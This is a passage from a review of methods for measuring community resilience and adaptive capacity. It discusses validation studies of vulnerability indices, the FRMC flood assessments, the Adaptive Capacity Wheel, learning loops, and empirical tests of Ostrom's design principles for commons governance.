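SoVI passed the test for applications and damaged homes but not for the other two outcomes. An index with weights chosen by experts passed for every outcome except property losses. SVI failed for all four outcomes and was significantly related to three of them in the wrong direction. In the Southeast, SVI had passed for losses and deaths.

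Manhattan may be part of the explanation. Both SoVI and SVI count having no car as a sign of vulnerability. That is reasonable in a small southern town, where people without a car may be unable to evacuate. SoVI also counts renting, and SVI counts housing in large apartment buildings. But many well-off people in Manhattan rent apartments in large buildings and take the subway. SoVI's factor for renters without cars was linked to less damage, and when Rufat and colleagues mapped the factor, they found that it was identifying Manhattan. An indicator that works in one region can therefore mislead in another, even within one country and for the same kind of hazard.

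The fourth model did best. It groups tracts with similar combinations of traits into five profiles instead of giving each tract a number, and all four outcomes differed significantly between profiles. This test is easier to pass than the ones applied to the other models, because it requires only that the groups differ. In a more detailed analysis, tracts with many elderly people, nursing homes and mobile homes did worse on all four outcomes, but the profile labelled "high vulnerability" did significantly worse only on property losses. Rufat had also developed the profile method, so an independent test on another storm would be useful.

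Profiles are still a promising idea. A city council that learns that a district has many nursing home residents knows to arrange transport for them, which it couldn't work out from a score of 0.7.

### Following places for years afterwards

Damage and deaths mostly reflect the first hours or days of a disaster. *The Development of Metrics For Community Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Burton, 2012) instead examines recovery on the Mississippi coast after Hurricane Katrina. Bakkensen and colleagues describe a later version of this work, in which Burton judged recovery by ranking photographs of places before and after the storm.

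Burton found that differences in recovery along the coast reflected location, the strength of the local economy, the type of housing, and residents' demographic traits and social ties. This supports the idea that conditions before a disaster affect recovery. But the evidence comes from one storm on one coast, and photographs of rebuilt houses don't show whether the same families live in them.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have tried to do this for the whole country. NIST has catalogued 56 resilience frameworks containing 3,298 indicators. In *A Review of Community Resilience Indicators Using a Systems Measurement Framework*, Gerst, Dillard and colleagues (2024) found that researchers can use the same indicator widely without agreeing on what it measures. *Methodological recommendations for content validation of community resilience indicators*,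 by Gerst, Dillard and Loerzel (2025), adds that most frameworks draw heavily on earlier literature and make no structured use of expert judgement. An indicator may therefore be common mainly because each new index copied it from an older one.

How counties are grouped depends heavily on the measures chosen. In *Validating Commonly Used Indicators for Community Resilience Measurement* (2023), Gu, Dillard and colleagues sorted about 3,000 counties into four groups of similar counties three times, each time with a different set of measures. Two sets drawn from the same 18 common indicators agreed on the group for 83% of counties. When a third set that included some less common measures was added to the comparison, all three agreed for only 36%. All three sets had passed a standard test of internal consistency.

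Two later NIST studies examine how communities fared after disasters. In *Selecting longitudinal community outcomes for resilience indicator validation* (2025), Gu, Dillard and colleagues followed 995 counties from two years before a presidential disaster declaration to five years after it. Each county had only one such declaration in that seven-year period. They classed each county as having resisted the shock, recovered from it or not recovered. For example, a county that kept all its jobs would have resisted, while one that lost 5% of them and regained them within the five years would have recovered.

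They started with 14 outcome indicators covering population, the economy, social vulnerability and health, and kept four: population, employment, the eviction rate and life expectancy. They chose these partly by how each indicator was distributed and partly by whether it was related in the expected way to damage and to the county's earlier characteristics. The second criterion helps to screen out noise, but it also favours outcomes that fit existing theory, which could make existing indices look better than they are.

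Gu, Dillard and Gerst then tested several widely used frameworks in *Assessment of community resilience frameworks* (2025), using 1,716 counties with at least one disaster declaration over two decades and a benchmark based on population, employment and life expectancy. More complex frameworks did not necessarily represent resilience any better. Frameworks that group indicators into categories and then combine them, as BRIC does, had some unintended links with the benchmark that were hard to interpret. Index makers usually add categories to cover more of the concept, which improves content validity but apparently does not reliably improve criterion validity. An assessor therefore has little reason to prefer a 75-indicator index to a 12-indicator one without seeing how each has performed.

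### Visiting communities before and after a flood

The American indices all rely on statistics collected by others, whereas the Flood Resilience Measurement for Communities (FRMC), developed by an alliance of researchers and aid organizations, starts with visits to communities. Local teams survey households, hold group discussions and interview officials. They then grade 44 "sources of resilience", such as evacuation plans and emergency food supplies, from A (best practice) to D (poor). The grades convert to scores from 100 for an A to 0 for a D, which the teams average for each of the five capitals used in research on livelihoods.

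Hochrainer-Stigler, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Community Resilience* that teams have used the current version of the FRMC in more than 320 communities in 20 countries. Different graders reached acceptably similar grades from the same data, especially where a grade needed little judgement. The FRMC is therefore reasonably consistent, but a consistent measure can still be a poor predictor.

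The alliance can test its predictions because its teams return after a flood and grade what happened. *Realized Resilience After Community Flood Events* (Chapagain, Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues, 2025) compares these grades with the grades from before the flood for 66 communities, home to about 154,000 people, in seven developing countries. Nearly half the communities were in Bangladesh. The floods killed 150 people and injured about 3,900.

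The table shows how much outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100, differed for every additional 10 points a community had in a capital before the flood. The analysis adjusted for the flood's rarity and the number of people exposed where doing so improved the model. An asterisk marks results that are significant only at the 10% level.

| Outcome after the flood | Difference for each 10 points more of a capital |
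|---|---|
| Damage to buildings and possessions (a higher score means less damage) | Physical +8, financial +4, natural +3* |
| Outside help, flood defences and crime | Financial +7, social +4, natural −3* |
| Life and health | Natural +7, physical +5 |
| Health care, transport, power and communications | Physical +12, natural +4, human −7 |
| Livelihoods | Natural +7, physical +6, financial +4 |
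| Mutual help, learning and early warning | Natural +7, financial −5 |

These are large differences, and the models explained between 41% and 79% of the variation in outcomes, far more than the models for American counties. Physical capital (infrastructure and essential supplies) and natural capital (the condition and management of land and water) mattered most. Human capital, which covers knowledge and skills, had no clear benefit for any of the six outcomes and was associated with worse performance of essential services. Chapagain and colleagues say this is difficult to explain. It also casts some doubt on the many indices that treat education and awareness as core parts of adaptive capacity.

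The results for deaths are less reliable. In the preferred model, each additional 10 points of physical capital was associated with about one fewer death per flood. But that model came from a procedure that drops the less useful variables, and when all five capitals were included, none was significantly linked to deaths. A separate analysis of the same 66 communities, reported by Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues, also found no link with deaths, though communities with more social and human capital had fewer injuries. Chapagain and colleagues had instead linked injuries to social and natural capital. Together, the two analyses give fairly good evidence that social capital prevents injuries but only weak evidence that any of the capitals prevents deaths.

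There are other reasons to be careful. The people who developed the FRMC also carried out the test. Some of the baseline indicators measure nearly the same thing as the outcomes, since a community that scored well beforehand on access to health care during floods will usually keep more of that access after the event. About half of the floods were of a size that comes every two years or so, and communities that handle those well may not be ready for a flood that comes once in fifty years.

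Even so, this is the best design among these studies. The teams measured capacity before the flood, used the same method everywhere and recorded many kinds of outcome, so they could see where a capacity did and did not help.

### Low losses, fast recovery and useful change

These tests disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. For example, three hypothetical towns of the same size could all have the same flood in 2010 and again in 2020.

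| Town | Damage in 2010 | Time until jobs return to their earlier level | Damage in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbank, which has a good flood wall | $2 million | 1 month | $2 million |
| Eastbank, which rebuilds the same houses in the same place | $20 million | 8 months | $20 million |
| Westbank, which moves its low-lying streets uphill | $20 million | 4 years | $3 million |

An index of walls and sturdy buildings could predict the damage in 2010 without showing how Eastbank and Westbank differ. An index of savings, insurance and attachment to place might predict Eastbank's quick recovery. Both indices could give Westbank a low score, even though it is the only town that changed in a useful way.

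Westbank's result could also depend on the time window, because the town would count as recovered in a study that ran for five years but not in one that stopped after three. If some families had moved to another county instead of uphill, a benchmark based on population would count their departure as a failure whether or not they were safer and better off.

In the FRMC results, communities with more financial capital suffered less damage to their buildings but did worse on the group of outcomes that includes learning from the flood. Chapagain and colleagues suggest that this reflects a difference between towns and villages, because larger communities tended to have more money but learned less from past floods. Averaging the five capitals into one score would hide this pattern.

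Useful change is the outcome closest to adaptive capacity and the one that matters for a civilization's correctability, but none of these studies tested it properly. Testing it properly would mean checking whether places with higher scores before one flood lost less in the next flood of similar size, after allowing for their losses in the first. The FRMC's users have revisited more than 290 communities, one to four years after the first visit, and graded the same 44 indicators again. Such a test should become possible as more of those communities flood a second time.

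## Rating institutions and their capacity to learn

Most indices that researchers have tested against disasters count things like doctors, savings and sturdy houses. To judge whether a flood agency would change a failed plan, an assessor has to look at the agency's rules instead. Gupta, Termeer and colleagues (2010), in *The Adaptive Capacity Wheel*, developed a method for this from a literature review and several brainstorming sessions.

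The Wheel rates institutions, meaning the written or unwritten rules, procedures and programmes that guide how people act and deal with one another. A Dutch water board's power to raise its own tax is an institution in this sense, while the board itself is an organization. An institution adds to adaptive capacity if it helps people adapt and they can change it when it stops working.

### Six dimensions and 22 criteria

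| Dimension | Criteria | A question for a flood agency |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Different views of the problem; many actors, levels and sectors; a range of solutions; redundancy | Is there a backup if the wall fails? |
| Learning capacity | Trust; single-loop learning; double-loop learning; open discussion of doubts; institutional memory | Does anyone check whether the last plan worked? |
| Room for autonomous change | Access to information; plans that people can follow; capacity to improvise | Can residents see the river gauges and act on them? |
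| Leadership | Visionary; entrepreneurial; collaborative | Does anyone plan beyond the next election? |
| Resources | Authority; people; money | Can the agency stop building on low ground? |
| Fair governance | Legitimacy; equity; responsiveness; accountability | Who answers for a bad decision? |

Institutions earn points here for some features that a budget office might want to cut. One is redundancy, which means having overlapping measures and backup systems that are not cost-effective. The argument for redundancy is that nobody knows beforehand which measure will work.

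Gupta, Termeer and colleagues (2011), in *Institutions for Adaptation*, set out five steps for using the Wheel.

1. Learn the criteria and choose a clear focus.
2. Gather evidence on each criterion from documents, interviews or observation.
3. Have several researchers score each criterion from −2 (the institution harms adaptive capacity) to +2 (it helps), and average the scores if necessary.
4. Discuss the results with the people involved, and revise the scores if there is good reason to.
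5. Colour the wheel from red to green, and always explain it in words.

The coloured wheel has the overall score at its centre, the six dimensions in a ring around it and the 22 criteria on the outside. The fourth step is useful because an agency's staff know things that no document contains, but it also gives them a chance to argue for higher scores.

### A green score with a red criterion

Suppose a flood agency measures every flood, publishes the data, admits what it doesn't know and improves its walls after each one. But the law requires it to hold back the river with walls, and nobody may question this requirement.

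| Learning criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Trust | +2 |
| Single-loop learning (improving routines) | +2 |
| Double-loop learning (changing assumptions) | −2 |
| Open discussion of doubts | +2 |
| Institutional memory | +2 |
| **Average** | **+1.2** |

Any average above 1 gets the best colour, so the agency's learning capacity is shown in dark green. But the agency will keep building better walls even if walls are the wrong solution.

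Something similar happened when Klostermann, Gupta and colleagues (2009), in *How to assess the adaptive capacity of legislation and policies*, rated a real law, the Dutch Law for the Protection of Nature. They gave it +2 each for single-loop learning, discussing doubts and institutional memory. It got −1 for trust, because anyone who wants to do something in a protected area must first prove that it is harmless, and −2 for double-loop learning, because its goals are fixed. Its average for learning was still +0.6, or light green. The law also scored −2 on all three kinds of leadership, but its total across all criteria was −3, which they coloured as neutral.

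The double-loop criterion is probably the closest of the 22 criteria to correctability, since a civilization on a wrong course needs people to question that course. A low score on it is also the easiest to miss in an average, because a high score for record-keeping can offset it.

### What the Wheel found in the Netherlands

Klostermann and colleagues summarized 93 Dutch, European and international documents or sets of documents and scored 23 of them, including the nature law. Total scores across the 22 criteria can range from −44 to +44. The National Water Plan scored highest, at 28, and six of the seven water documents scored between 18 and 28. Four of the five nature documents scored between −11 and 1.

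Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to history and outlook. Dutch water managers have centuries of experience, a tradition of cooperation and secure funding. Nature policy tries to restore an earlier state, such as the Netherlands of 1850, within fixed boundaries, which becomes harder as the climate changes.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a law is bad. Klostermann and colleagues treat it as a reason to take a second look, and accept that conservation inherently conflicts with adaptation. People often deliberately make rules hard to change. If developers could reopen the goals of a nature reserve whenever they had a plausible argument, the reserve might not last long.

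High scores also need scrutiny. The UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol scored 22, although governments working under the convention took eight years to make their adaptation goal specific. A treaty can give governments many opportunities to adapt that they don't use.

The Dutch team also studied how institutions work in practice. In the Wadden Sea, a coastal nature area, institutions scored well on learning capacity but negatively on the other dimensions. As at Lake Mendota, people could learn a good deal without changing course. Politics focused on short-term matters such as next year's mussels, and there was no debate about the long-term safety of the islands.

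Giving people more freedom to act can also go wrong. Dutch authorities made house and land owners responsible for dealing with rainwater on their property, but many owners didn't know about the rule or couldn't do much about the water. Some municipalities stepped in to help, which left residents even less sure who was responsible. An assessor reading only the rule might have scored it well on room for autonomous change.

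### Adding motivation and belief

*Assessing institutional capacities to adapt to climate change* (Grothmann, Grecksch and colleagues, 2013) added two dimensions to the Wheel because people with the means to adapt often don't. Adaptation motivation is whether people want to adapt, and adaptation belief is whether they think they can.

The researchers tried the longer version on four sectors around Bremen and Oldenburg in north-west Germany, with five to eight interviews in each. Most interviewees were administrators or staff of expert bodies such as dike associations. To assess motivation, the researchers asked how relevant adaptation was in the person's organization, given everything else it had to do. To assess belief, they asked each person to pick the three most necessary and effective adaptation measures, discuss the obstacles, and then rate how feasible each measure was.

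| Sector | Motivation | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Flood and coastal protection | High | High |
| Civil protection | Medium | High |
| Water management | Medium | Low |
| Regional planning | Low | Medium |

In water management, belief was rated lower than any other dimension, and Grothmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the managers underestimated what they could do. In civil protection it was rated highest, which suggested overconfidence. Both interpretations are valid only if the original six dimensions measure real capacity. The water managers may have known about obstacles that the researchers missed.

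Grothmann and colleagues acknowledge that officials responsible for protecting the public may also feel obliged to sound confident. The region had so far coped with every storm surge, so nothing had tested that confidence.

The planners' low motivation probably came from frustration at lacking the authority to carry out adaptation measures. If so, that lack of authority lowered their scores for both resources and motivation, and the overall score counted one problem twice. The extension is still worthwhile because it adds only a few questions and helps a regional government see which sectors may need persuading and which need more power or money.

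### Agreement, weights and outcomes

A score that depends on judgement is only useful if different people reach similar scores from the same evidence. Researchers often check this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 13 of the 22 criteria (59%) and would have agreed on 30% by chance, kappa is (0.59 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.41, which would be a mediocre result.

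Neither the Dutch nor the German team reported such a figure. In the Dutch study, one researcher scored each document, a sector expert reviewed the scores, and three researchers then settled them in discussion. In the German study, a second rater reviewed the scores, and the two raters discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. Discussion may well improve the scores, but it doesn't show what another team would have concluded. Klostermann and colleagues found some of their choices inconsistent when they compared documents criterion by criterion. They had particular trouble choosing between 1 and 2, and between −1 and −2.

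As in ND-GAIN, some of the weighting is accidental. When Klostermann and colleagues added up the scores for all 22 criteria, learning could contribute up to 10 points and leadership only 6. They knew this was a problem but had no evidence for better weights. Some criteria also conflict, since a strong leader may leave less room for a variety of views, so a perfect score on every criterion may be impossible.

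The German team let raters give some criteria more weight if they justified it in writing. This is sensible when one weakness could block everything else, but it makes sectors harder to compare. Their preprint also uses an odd scoring rule, which divides scores on the six original dimensions by 5 and scores on the two new ones by 4, averages the results and labels anything from 0.34 to 0.66 "medium". A sector that scored 2, or "low", on all eight dimensions would average (6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5)/8, or about 0.43, and be labelled "medium".

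The UN also has not settled how far to standardize such assessments. A note for the UNFCCC's Adaptation Committee includes the question of what level of standardization would suit such different countries and sectors.

The most serious problem is the lack of evidence that the scores predict anything. Klostermann and colleagues wrote that "there is no proof" that a perfect score would lead to better adaptation. They allowed that adaptation might be easiest where no institutions stand in the way, or that adaptation might change institutions instead of the other way around. They proposed checking whether more adaptation follows high-scoring laws. Until someone has shown that it does, the Wheel is better suited to starting a discussion inside an agency than to ranking agencies or deciding which to fund.

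### One flood agency and three loops

The Wheel's two learning loops come from *Theory in Practice* (1974), by the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Argyris later compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether the thermostat's setting is right. Other writers added a third loop, in which people change the values or governing rules that shape their assumptions.

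The invented city with a wall along Old Town shows how the three differ. When the river comes over the wall one spring, the city's flood agency raises the wall by half a metre and inspects it twice as often. This is single-loop learning, because the agency has changed its actions but still assumes that its job is to keep the river out of Old Town.

After the next flood, an engineer shows that the higher wall has pushed more water into Millside. The agency responds with double-loop learning. It gives up the assumption that a higher wall makes the city safer, buys farmland upstream where the river can spread out, and lowers part of the wall.

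Residents then ask why the agency took so long to notice Millside. The law required the agency to minimize property damage, so expensive houses counted for more than cheap ones. Only property owners could vote for its board. The city changes the law so that the agency must protect people's homes whatever they are worth, and gives renters a vote. This is triple-loop learning, and it affects every later decision, including ones unrelated to the wall.

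Gupta and colleagues found a case in which learning stopped at the first loop. Dutch planners learned a lot about how to build houses in Westergouwe, a low-lying development area, but did not consider whether to build them somewhere else.

Argyris and Schön also distinguished the theory that people profess from the one that guides what they do. This is a problem for anyone who scores documents. For instance, Klostermann and colleagues gave points for learning to a law that required an evaluation every four years, but an agency can publish these evaluations and ignore them.

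The water governance researcher Pahl-Wostl used all three loops in a 2009 framework for studying how resource management systems learn, and has since listed signs of each loop that an assessor could look for in the networks of people involved. In the first loop, nobody questions established roles. In the second, people seek advice from outside their usual network, and people who can connect different groups become more important. In the third, new groups hold established roles and power has shifted. In the flood city, an assessor could check minutes and board elections to see when Millside's renters first spoke at a meeting and when they first won a vote.

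### Doubts about the third loop

*The origins and conceptualizations of 'triple-loop' learning* (Tosey, Visser and Saunders, 2012) found that writers use the term in three ways. Some mean a level above Argyris and Schön's two loops, some mean learning how to learn, and some draw on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of a rare and profound change in how a person sees the world. The paper also found that these ideas lack empirical support.

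Because of this disagreement, two assessors could agree on all the facts about the flood city and still rate it differently. Giving renters a vote would count as triple-loop learning if the term means changing the governing rules. If it means learning how to learn, the agency would have to change how it learns, perhaps by having independent investigators review every flood. It would be safer for assessors to record what changed, such as "renters gained the vote in 2031", and leave out the label.

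Tosey and colleagues also warn against assuming that higher levels of learning are always better. If the wall leaked because an inspector missed a valve, the right response is to fix the valve and improve the inspections. An agency that reconsidered its whole purpose after each leak would exhaust its staff and probably be worse at preventing floods.

### When learning counts as social

Agencies often say that a public workshop produced "social learning". Reed, Evely and Cundill (2010), in *What is social learning?*, written with eight other researchers, objected that people often confuse social learning with participation, and make many claims for it that they don't substantiate. Their test has three parts:

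- the people involved understand something differently;
- the change spreads beyond them to a wider group;
- it spreads through contact between people in a social network.

If 40 residents attend a workshop about the wall, their attendance alone doesn't meet any of the three conditions. If a questionnaire shows that 30 of them now understand why Millside floods, the workshop meets the first. If a survey six months later finds the same understanding among neighbours who did not attend, it may meet the second. It meets the third only if those neighbours learned this from other people, not from a leaflet they each read at home.

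The test is much stricter than counting workshops because it separates participation from learning, but it doesn't require that what people learn is true. For example, a rumour that the agency floods Millside on purpose could pass all three parts.

### How researchers have measured learning

*Social Learning and Natural Resource Management* (Rodela, 2011) reviewed journal articles on the subject and identified three approaches, which look for learning in individuals, in networks or in whole systems of resource management. An assessor can find learning with one approach and none with another. For example, everyone at a workshop might change their mind while the city's rules stay the same.

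*Stimulating Learning through Policy Experimentation* looks mainly at individuals. It covers 173 people who took part in 18 Dutch policy experiments on adapting to climate change. They reported that they gained knowledge and built better relationships with other participants, but that their goals and values changed less. This fits the idea that the deeper kinds of learning are rarer, but it may only mean that people notice a new fact more easily than a shift in their own values.

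*Adaptive water management and policy learning in a changing climate* (2011), by Huntjens, Pahl-Wostl and colleagues, compares eight whole water management regimes in Europe, Africa and Asia. It uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which applies set logic to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome across cases. The conditions were characteristics of each regime, and the outcome was its level of policy learning. The study used a version of QCA that allows several levels of a condition, such as weak, moderate or strong cooperation, whereas a simple version records only whether the condition is present or absent.

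They found higher levels of policy learning where well-integrated cooperation was combined with advanced information management. This makes sense because good flood data are of little use if only one ministry sees them, and officials who meet every month without data may just repeat their opinions.

Eight cases can't establish much more than that. Four conditions with three levels each would allow 81 combinations, and eight regimes can cover at most eight of them. Cooperation could also result from learning, or both could result from something else, such as a recent disaster that frightened people into action. Because the study measured learning as its outcome, it can't show whether the regimes that learned more lost less in later floods and droughts.

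Huntjens, Pahl-Wostl and Grin compared four of these regimes in an earlier study, *Climate change adaptation in European river basins*, and found that where one kind of extreme dominated, people paid too little attention to others. People in the Alentejo region of Portugal concentrated on drought, and those in Rivierenland in the Netherlands concentrated on floods. The trade-off between specified and general resilience therefore seems to apply to learning too.

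Very little research follows learning from beginning to end. *Systematic learning in water governance* (Kochskämper, Koontz and Newig, 2021) examines five local projects to improve water quality, in which managers were supposed to try something, check the result and adjust. Managers have used this approach since the 1970s, but the paper reports few empirical studies that cover the full cycle. *Does knowledge co-production influence adaptive capacity?* (2025) reports a similar gap for research in which scientists work with the people who will use their results. Funding for such work is growing fast, but few evaluations connect it to indicators of adaptive capacity.

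Institutions may find repeating the cycle the hardest part. *Assessing the adaptive capacity of multi-level water governance* (2018) examines a freshwater lake in Sweden whose managers would need to bring ecological knowledge into decisions, keep using it to adjust, and organize flexibly across levels of government. Repeated feedback and learning was the hardest of these to build into the institutions. An assessor who visits once could easily miss this, because an agency that has just finished its first review looks much like one that will review its work every year.

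### Changed minds, changed rules and better outcomes

These studies all use the word "learning" but measure different changes. In the flood city, an assessor could look for three kinds of evidence.

| What changed | Evidence | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | The share of agency staff who think the wall harms Millside rises from 20% to 70% | The staff may have no power to act |
| Rules | Every new wall needs a study of flooding downstream | Officials may approve every study without reading it |
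| Outcomes | In a flood of the same size, the number of people flooded in Millside falls from 12,000 to 5,000 | Residents may have moved away because rents rose |

Each can happen without the others. A national law could force the agency to study downstream flooding even if its engineers still thought the idea was silly. The engineers could all change their minds while the council refused to pay for anything. Ten dry years would improve the outcome without anyone learning anything.

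Surveys of workshops and policy experiments mostly measure whether participants changed their minds. The Wheel mostly rates rules, and Grothmann and colleagues' extension adds some of what people want and believe. The tests of community indices measured outcomes but rarely checked whether anyone had learned. An assessor needs all three kinds of evidence, preferably from the same place and over more than one flood.

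Dates would help to connect them. Suppose an engineer first warns about Millside in 2026, the agency accepts the warning in 2030, the rule changes in 2034 and the new land for the river is ready in 2040. The city took 14 years to learn and adapt. If serious floods come about once a decade, Millside has probably flooded again in the meantime. The dates also show that convincing the agency took four years, changing the rule took four and preparing the land took six. Neither a score of +1.2 for learning capacity nor a finding that the agency had reached the second loop would include this information.

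## Checking local rules against Ostrom's design principles

Farmers, fishers and villagers often run a canal, fishing ground or forest themselves, with no agency for an assessor to rate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom set out a checklist of eight "design principles" for such places in *Governing the Commons* (1990), after comparing communities that had looked after a shared resource for generations with others that had failed. The checklist is older than the Adaptive Capacity Wheel, and researchers have tested it far more.

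Common-pool resources are hard to fence off, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of such a resource were trapped into overusing it, so the solution had to come from outside. *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2009) explains why theorists expected users not to solve the problem themselves. A good rule benefits even users who did not help create or enforce it, so each user has a reason to leave that work to others. Yet field researchers found many communities whose members wrote rules, followed them as long as most others did, and punished cheats at their own expense. In laboratory experiments, people overharvested when they chose anonymously and could not talk, but not when they could talk face to face.

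Ostrom's group at Indiana University looked for specific rules that the long-lasting communities shared. They found none, but the communities had some more general features in common.

### Eight principles on one canal

In a hypothetical example, a canal carries water from a mountain stream past 40 farms. Upstream farmers can take water before it reaches the farms downstream, and the canal silts up unless people dig it out every spring.

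1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows which 40 families may take water and where the canal system ends. People are more willing to dig if outsiders can't take the water.
2. **Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to costs.** Turns get shorter in August, when the stream is low. A family with two hectares gets twice as much water as a family with one, and digs for twice as many days. If the bottom farms dug just as much but got little water, they would soon stop digging.
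3. **A say in the rules.** Most of the farmers can help change them. Those at the bottom notice first when water runs short, and a vote lets them do something about it.
4. **Monitoring.** Someone checks the gates and the water level, and that person is a farmer or answers to the farmers. People keep to their turns more readily if they can see that others do. Monitoring costs almost nothing when farms irrigate in order, because the next farmer in line is watching.
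5. **Graduated sanctions.** Taking an extra hour of water earns a warning the first time and a lost turn the third. A harsh penalty for an honest mistake could start a feud, while having no penalty would discourage everyone who keeps the rules.
6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Neighbours who disagree about a broken gate can go to a committee that evening instead of a distant court.
7. **A recognized right to organize.** Officials don't overturn the farmers' rules and replace them with ones written by people who have never seen the canal.
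8. **Nested organizations.** The farmers send a delegate to an association that divides the stream among six canals, a simple form of polycentric governance. Good rules on one canal are no help if the canal above it takes all the water.

Ostrom expected several of these principles to reinforce one another. For instance, a farmer who helped write a rule is probably more willing to report someone who breaks it.

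### How well each principle did in 77 cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, rated 91 studies relevant to the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people rated each study, and the lower rating counted when they disagreed. The mean was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine mainly theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the opposition came from arguments about the principles rather than from cases that contradicted them. Studies that never mentioned the principles scored no lower (3.97) than studies that did (3.60), so researchers who favored Ostrom's work don't seem to have inflated the result.

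The team also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it followed. They split three of the principles in two, which made 11 parts. A case supports a part if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. 53 cases supported the part on user boundaries and 10 did not, a ratio of 5.3.

| Part | Cases with data | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per opposing case |
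|---|---|---|---|---|
| User boundaries | 63 | 94% | 27% | 5.3 |
| Resource boundaries | 42 | 85% | 56% | 2.2 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 100% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Benefits match costs | 22 | 92% | 10% | 10.0 |
| A say in the rules | 49 | 77% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Monitors present | 63 | 91% | 36% | 3.8 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 38 | 93% | 11% | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 76% | 37% | 2.3 |
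| Dispute settlement | 42 | 93% | 57% | 3.2 |
| Right to organize | 51 | 90% | 65% | 2.2 |
| Nested organizations | 51 | 87% | 65% | 2.0 |

Of Ostrom's principles, accountable monitors and a match between benefits and costs best separate successes from failures, though data on both were scarce. Two forests in Nepal show why accountability may matter. In one, villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no control over them, and people were starting to cut too much timber.

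Nested organizations are a much weaker sign, since about two-thirds of the failures had them too. Their ratio of 2.0 also overstates the connection. Most of the cases succeeded and most had nested organizations, so the ratio would have been about 1.3 even if nesting and success were unrelated.

Critics object to some of the principles themselves. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, which suits erratic rainfall better than a fixed boundary would. In a district of western Zimbabwe, people preferred taking the time to reach consensus about water to imposing penalties. An assessor using the principles might give both communities low scores even though their arrangements work.

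### Which combinations mattered

A community might need several principles at once, and testing each one separately would miss this. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries) to look for combinations. They also defined success more strictly, requiring that the resource had not deteriorated and that users had no serious problems with conflict or trust.

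The 39 successes had 8.7 of the 11 parts on average, and the 30 failures had 4.3. These averages count a part only if the coders found evidence of it, so a community whose author never mentioned penalties was scored as if it had none. Part of the gap could therefore exist because authors described successful communities more fully than failed ones.

Baggio and colleagues used QCA, as Huntjens and colleagues had, but the method cannot handle missing data and only 27 cases were complete. They ran it once on the complete cases, once on the full set with every missing part marked absent, and once on the full set with every missing part marked present. The results changed enough that they warn against treating any one combination as a general recipe.

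In the complete cases, irrigation systems and forests succeeded with every part except nested organizations, or with every part except a say in the rules. Successful fisheries had all 11 parts. However, coders could not tell whether monitors were accountable in 13 of the 20 fisheries, so the result for fisheries rests on seven cases at most. The 11 parts can also be combined in 2,048 ways, and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them.

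A broader pattern seems more reliable. In all three sectors, successful communities usually had rules that fitted local conditions and matched benefits to costs, while failed ones rarely did. Other parts mattered more for some resources than for others:

- **Irrigation:** monitoring and graduated sanctions mattered more. A farmer at the bottom of a canal need only look upstream to see why there is no water.
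- **Forests:** accountable monitors and graduated sanctions mattered more.
- **Fisheries:** clear rules about who may fish mattered more, especially for species such as tuna that move over large areas and are hard to monitor.

### Why the counts may flatter the principles

The cases come from published research, and researchers probably write more often about communities that have lasted or collapsed dramatically than about canals that people quietly abandoned. The coding is also uncertain. Barnett, Baggio and colleagues (2016) report in *An iterative approach to case study analysis* that there was low agreement between their coding and that of Cox's team, although both teams had read the same cases.

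Barnett and colleagues re-examined nine cases that did not fit the pattern. Five communities had failed despite having at least eight of the parts, and four had succeeded with five or fewer, though the accounts of those four were so incomplete that more parts may have been present.

Two of the failures were irrigation communities in the Almería region of southern Spain, each with nine of the 11 parts. Demand for their crops was high, and farmers installed drip irrigation, which uses water more efficiently. They then irrigated so much more land that total water use rose. Private wells let them keep pumping as the groundwater fell, and the aquifer grew saltier. The communities had active monitors but no effective way to monitor the groundwater. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the rules had stopped fitting local conditions.

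Barnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a Bolivian forest. The Yuracaré people there protected fruit trees and game but treated timber as surplus, and they cut too much of it when outside demand grew. The original coders could not tell whether the rules fitted local conditions. After rereading the case, Barnett and colleagues suggested changing the entry to "absent". They may be right, but anyone who knows that a forest has declined can easily conclude that its rules didn't fit, so some of the strong support for this principle may be hindsight.

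Cause and effect can also run the other way. Two earlier statistical studies had linked hired guards to healthier forests in the Indian Himalaya and to more cooperation over irrigation in India. A third, covering 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, which it attributed to villagers hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. An assessor who visited only once might see a guard and a poor forest and wrongly conclude that monitoring doesn't work.

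For research on adaptive capacity, the most important limit is that the outcome studied is longevity. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* treats permanence across generations as a mark of these institutions, and Cox's team counted long-term management as success. An institution that has lasted for 300 years has probably adapted to something, but it may also have lasted because little changed around it. The Spanish communities did well on the checklist but failed to respond to new wells and markets.

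### Testing the principles when water varies

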